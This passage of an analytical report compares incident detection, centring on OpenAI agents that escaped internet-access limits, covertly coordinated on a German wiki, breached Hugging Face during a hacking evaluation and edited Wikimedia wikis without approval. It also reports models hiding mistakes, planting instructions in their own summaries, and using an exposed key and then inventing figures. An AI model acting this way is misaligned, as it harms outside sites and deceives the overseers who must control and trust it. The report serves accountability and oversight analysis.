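The researchers infer that OpenAI knew by 22 June, because internet addresses linked to the company visited the wiki on 21 and 22 June and the agents' activity then stopped abruptly. The visits alone would be fairly weak evidence. An automatic service could have made them, and the researchers also found traffic from a ChatGPT service that fetches web pages. The inference is much stronger because the edits stopped right after the visits.

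*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied the narrower claim that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki but wouldn't give the date, which might have settled when OpenAI knew. It seems likely that OpenAI knew in June, but the company hasn't confirmed it.

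### The Hugging Face breach

A separate group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, during a test of hacking skill. OpenAI's monitoring had already detected signs of trouble. In a letter to the company drawing on the published reports, Casar (2026), a member of Congress from Texas, writes that agents first got past OpenAI's limits on internet access on 26 May, and that its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July. The evaluations continued both times.

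According to The Indian Express, agents caused an outage of an internal system at OpenAI, and the security staff treated it as a fault to fix. They investigated, patched the weakness and restarted the tests, but the agents found other routes. OpenAI has admitted that its researchers didn't understand the wider significance of what they had found.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI had the first warning, but Hugging Face was the first to recognise an attack.

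| Date in 2026 | What happened | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents first edit DseWiki | The wiki's edit history |
| By 19 June | Moderators are deleting the agents' pages | An agent's message about it |
| 21–22 June | Someone or something at OpenAI visits the wiki, and the activity stops | Visitor records, from which researchers infer that OpenAI knew |
| 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI's security systems flag agents in its cyber evaluations | Published reports, as Casar summarises them |
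| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | Its own announcement |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | Its own announcement |
| 4–5 September | Researchers and Reuters reveal the wiki activity, and OpenAI confirms it | Their report and OpenAI's statement |

Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity in June. Outsiders would have asked whether other agents were doing the same thing. But OpenAI's staff saw two warnings in the evaluations that led to the attack and carried on. News about a different group of agents might not have changed their minds, unless it brought outside pressure.

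OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, organisations that study AI risks, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to Redwood Research, they worked at OpenAI for six days without payment and looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, and according to METR (2026), confirming OpenAI's report was also out of scope. The review therefore gives independent evidence of what the agents did, but not of whether the repairs work.

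The review's terms drew criticism. Casar objects that the reviewers couldn't study the message boards that agents had used since May. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access and have to weigh how hard they can push. His worry is fair, but the review still revealed unflattering facts, including that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

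### More websites and an outage in May

Once people knew what to look for, volunteers soon found other sites with similar messages, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes. A Reuters story carried by Euronext put the number at ten or more. OpenAI replied that its wider review had so far found nothing to match the severity or scale of the Hugging Face incident. It did not directly say how many sites its agents had used.

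The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own records after reading these reports and published the results on 5 October. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that OpenAI's agents had edited the foundation's wikis without the approval required for bots and had tried and failed to misuse a shared notepad. Digital Trends' *Wikipedia says rogue OpenAI agents attacked its platforms and hammered its servers* adds that nearly all the edits were practice edits that ordinary readers wouldn't see. The foundation found no stolen data and no sign that agents had used its sites to coordinate.

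The agents also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of a Wikimedia service in May. Wikimedia's engineers knew about the outage at the time, but the agents emerged as a possible cause only nearly five months later, through other people's discoveries. Wikimedia complained about how much effort it took to find any of this, and many smaller sites couldn't carry out a similar investigation.

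### OpenAI's disclosure framework

In its statement on the wiki, OpenAI promised rules for when it would disclose misalignment, its term for behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or limits. It published them on 16 September as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six incidents. The company had previously made such disclosures in what it called an "ad hoc" way, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, and had often waited until it could combine several in one document.

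Any OpenAI employee can now flag an incident. Safety and alignment staff investigate it and decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publication. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed timetable.

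OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have gone on this last track (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). The wiki activity would plausibly have gone there too, since it also affected outsiders. The framework therefore sets deadlines for incidents that stay inside the company but none for those where other people most need a warning. Because complicated attacks take longer to understand, OpenAI could publish a short first notice within days and the full account later, much as the EU's rules allow an incomplete first report. The framework is also voluntary, and OpenAI decides which incidents are worth publishing.

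### Problems that organisations caught themselves

OpenAI's six reports are evidence that its internal monitoring sometimes works. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates when OpenAI discovered several of the problems. On 9 August it found that a research model had inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its own work. On 9 July it found that copies of a model in training were using such summaries to hide mistakes. On 25 May it found that a model had used someone's exposed access key without permission, then invented the figures it had failed to retrieve.

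The public heard about that last discovery 114 days later. One of the incidents may also have gone unnoticed for months. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates an unauthorised file upload to October 2025, and OpenAI appears to have discovered it in May 2026.

In July, OpenAI reported another problem it had caught, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz. The company had given some staff limited, monitored access to an unreleased model and saw unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed. This is a good reason to watch a system closely after testing ends. But the evidence available to outsiders for all these cases is mainly OpenAI's own account.

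Other cases are easier to check. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the University of Michigan's hospital turned off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and was causing spurious alerts. The hospital acted more than a year before Wong's group published its validation, although for a different reason. A separate count of alerts at 24 hospitals supports this account, with alerts rising by 43% in the early weeks of the pandemic while the number of patients fell by 35%.

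In the Dutch case, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo in March 2017 saying that the authority had treated the Eindhoven parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors set it aside, and parliament saw it only in 2020. The alerts at OpenAI on 27 June and 5 July were also correct warnings that reached people who didn't act on them. If we counted only who spoke publicly first, we would wrongly class both cases as failures to notice.

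Even so, these cases can't show how often internal monitoring succeeds, because faults that a company fixes early rarely become public, as with Bajaj's incidents. A company that fixes 95 of its 100 faults and one that fixes only five will look the same from outside if outsiders find five at each. The four main cases became famous largely because outsiders exposed them, so outsiders would be expected to feature prominently in them.

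OpenAI has begun publishing problems it caught internally, but this would help only if it published all of them or a random sample. OpenAI warns that its six reports don't indicate how often misalignment occurs. The sycophancy of the GPT-4o update, which the company withdrew within days, became public mostly because the update had already reached millions of users.

| | Epic sepsis model | Waymo in Austin | Dutch childcare benefits | OpenAI's agents |
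|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner's measures showed | AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | Few injury crashes | Mistakes in the applications it checked | Security alerts before the Hugging Face breach, and no published figures for the wiki |
| Who noticed first | Researchers at a hospital that used the model | The school district, from its bus cameras | Parents, then their lawyer | Wiki moderators, and OpenAI's own security systems in the other case |
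| How long it took | About two and a half years from the first patient studied to publication | Three months from the first violations to the request to stop | One year to the first complaints, about seven to the ruling on nationality | Under four weeks for the moderators, over three months for the public |
| Who could act | Epic, and each hospital for its own alerts | Waymo and NHTSA | The tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts | OpenAI |
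| Whether anyone checked the correction | Researchers retested only the original model, and each hospital must check its own new version | Yes, the bus cameras showed that violations continued | Regulators confirmed the removal of nationality, but repairing the harm has been slow | The outside review did not cover OpenAI's repairs |
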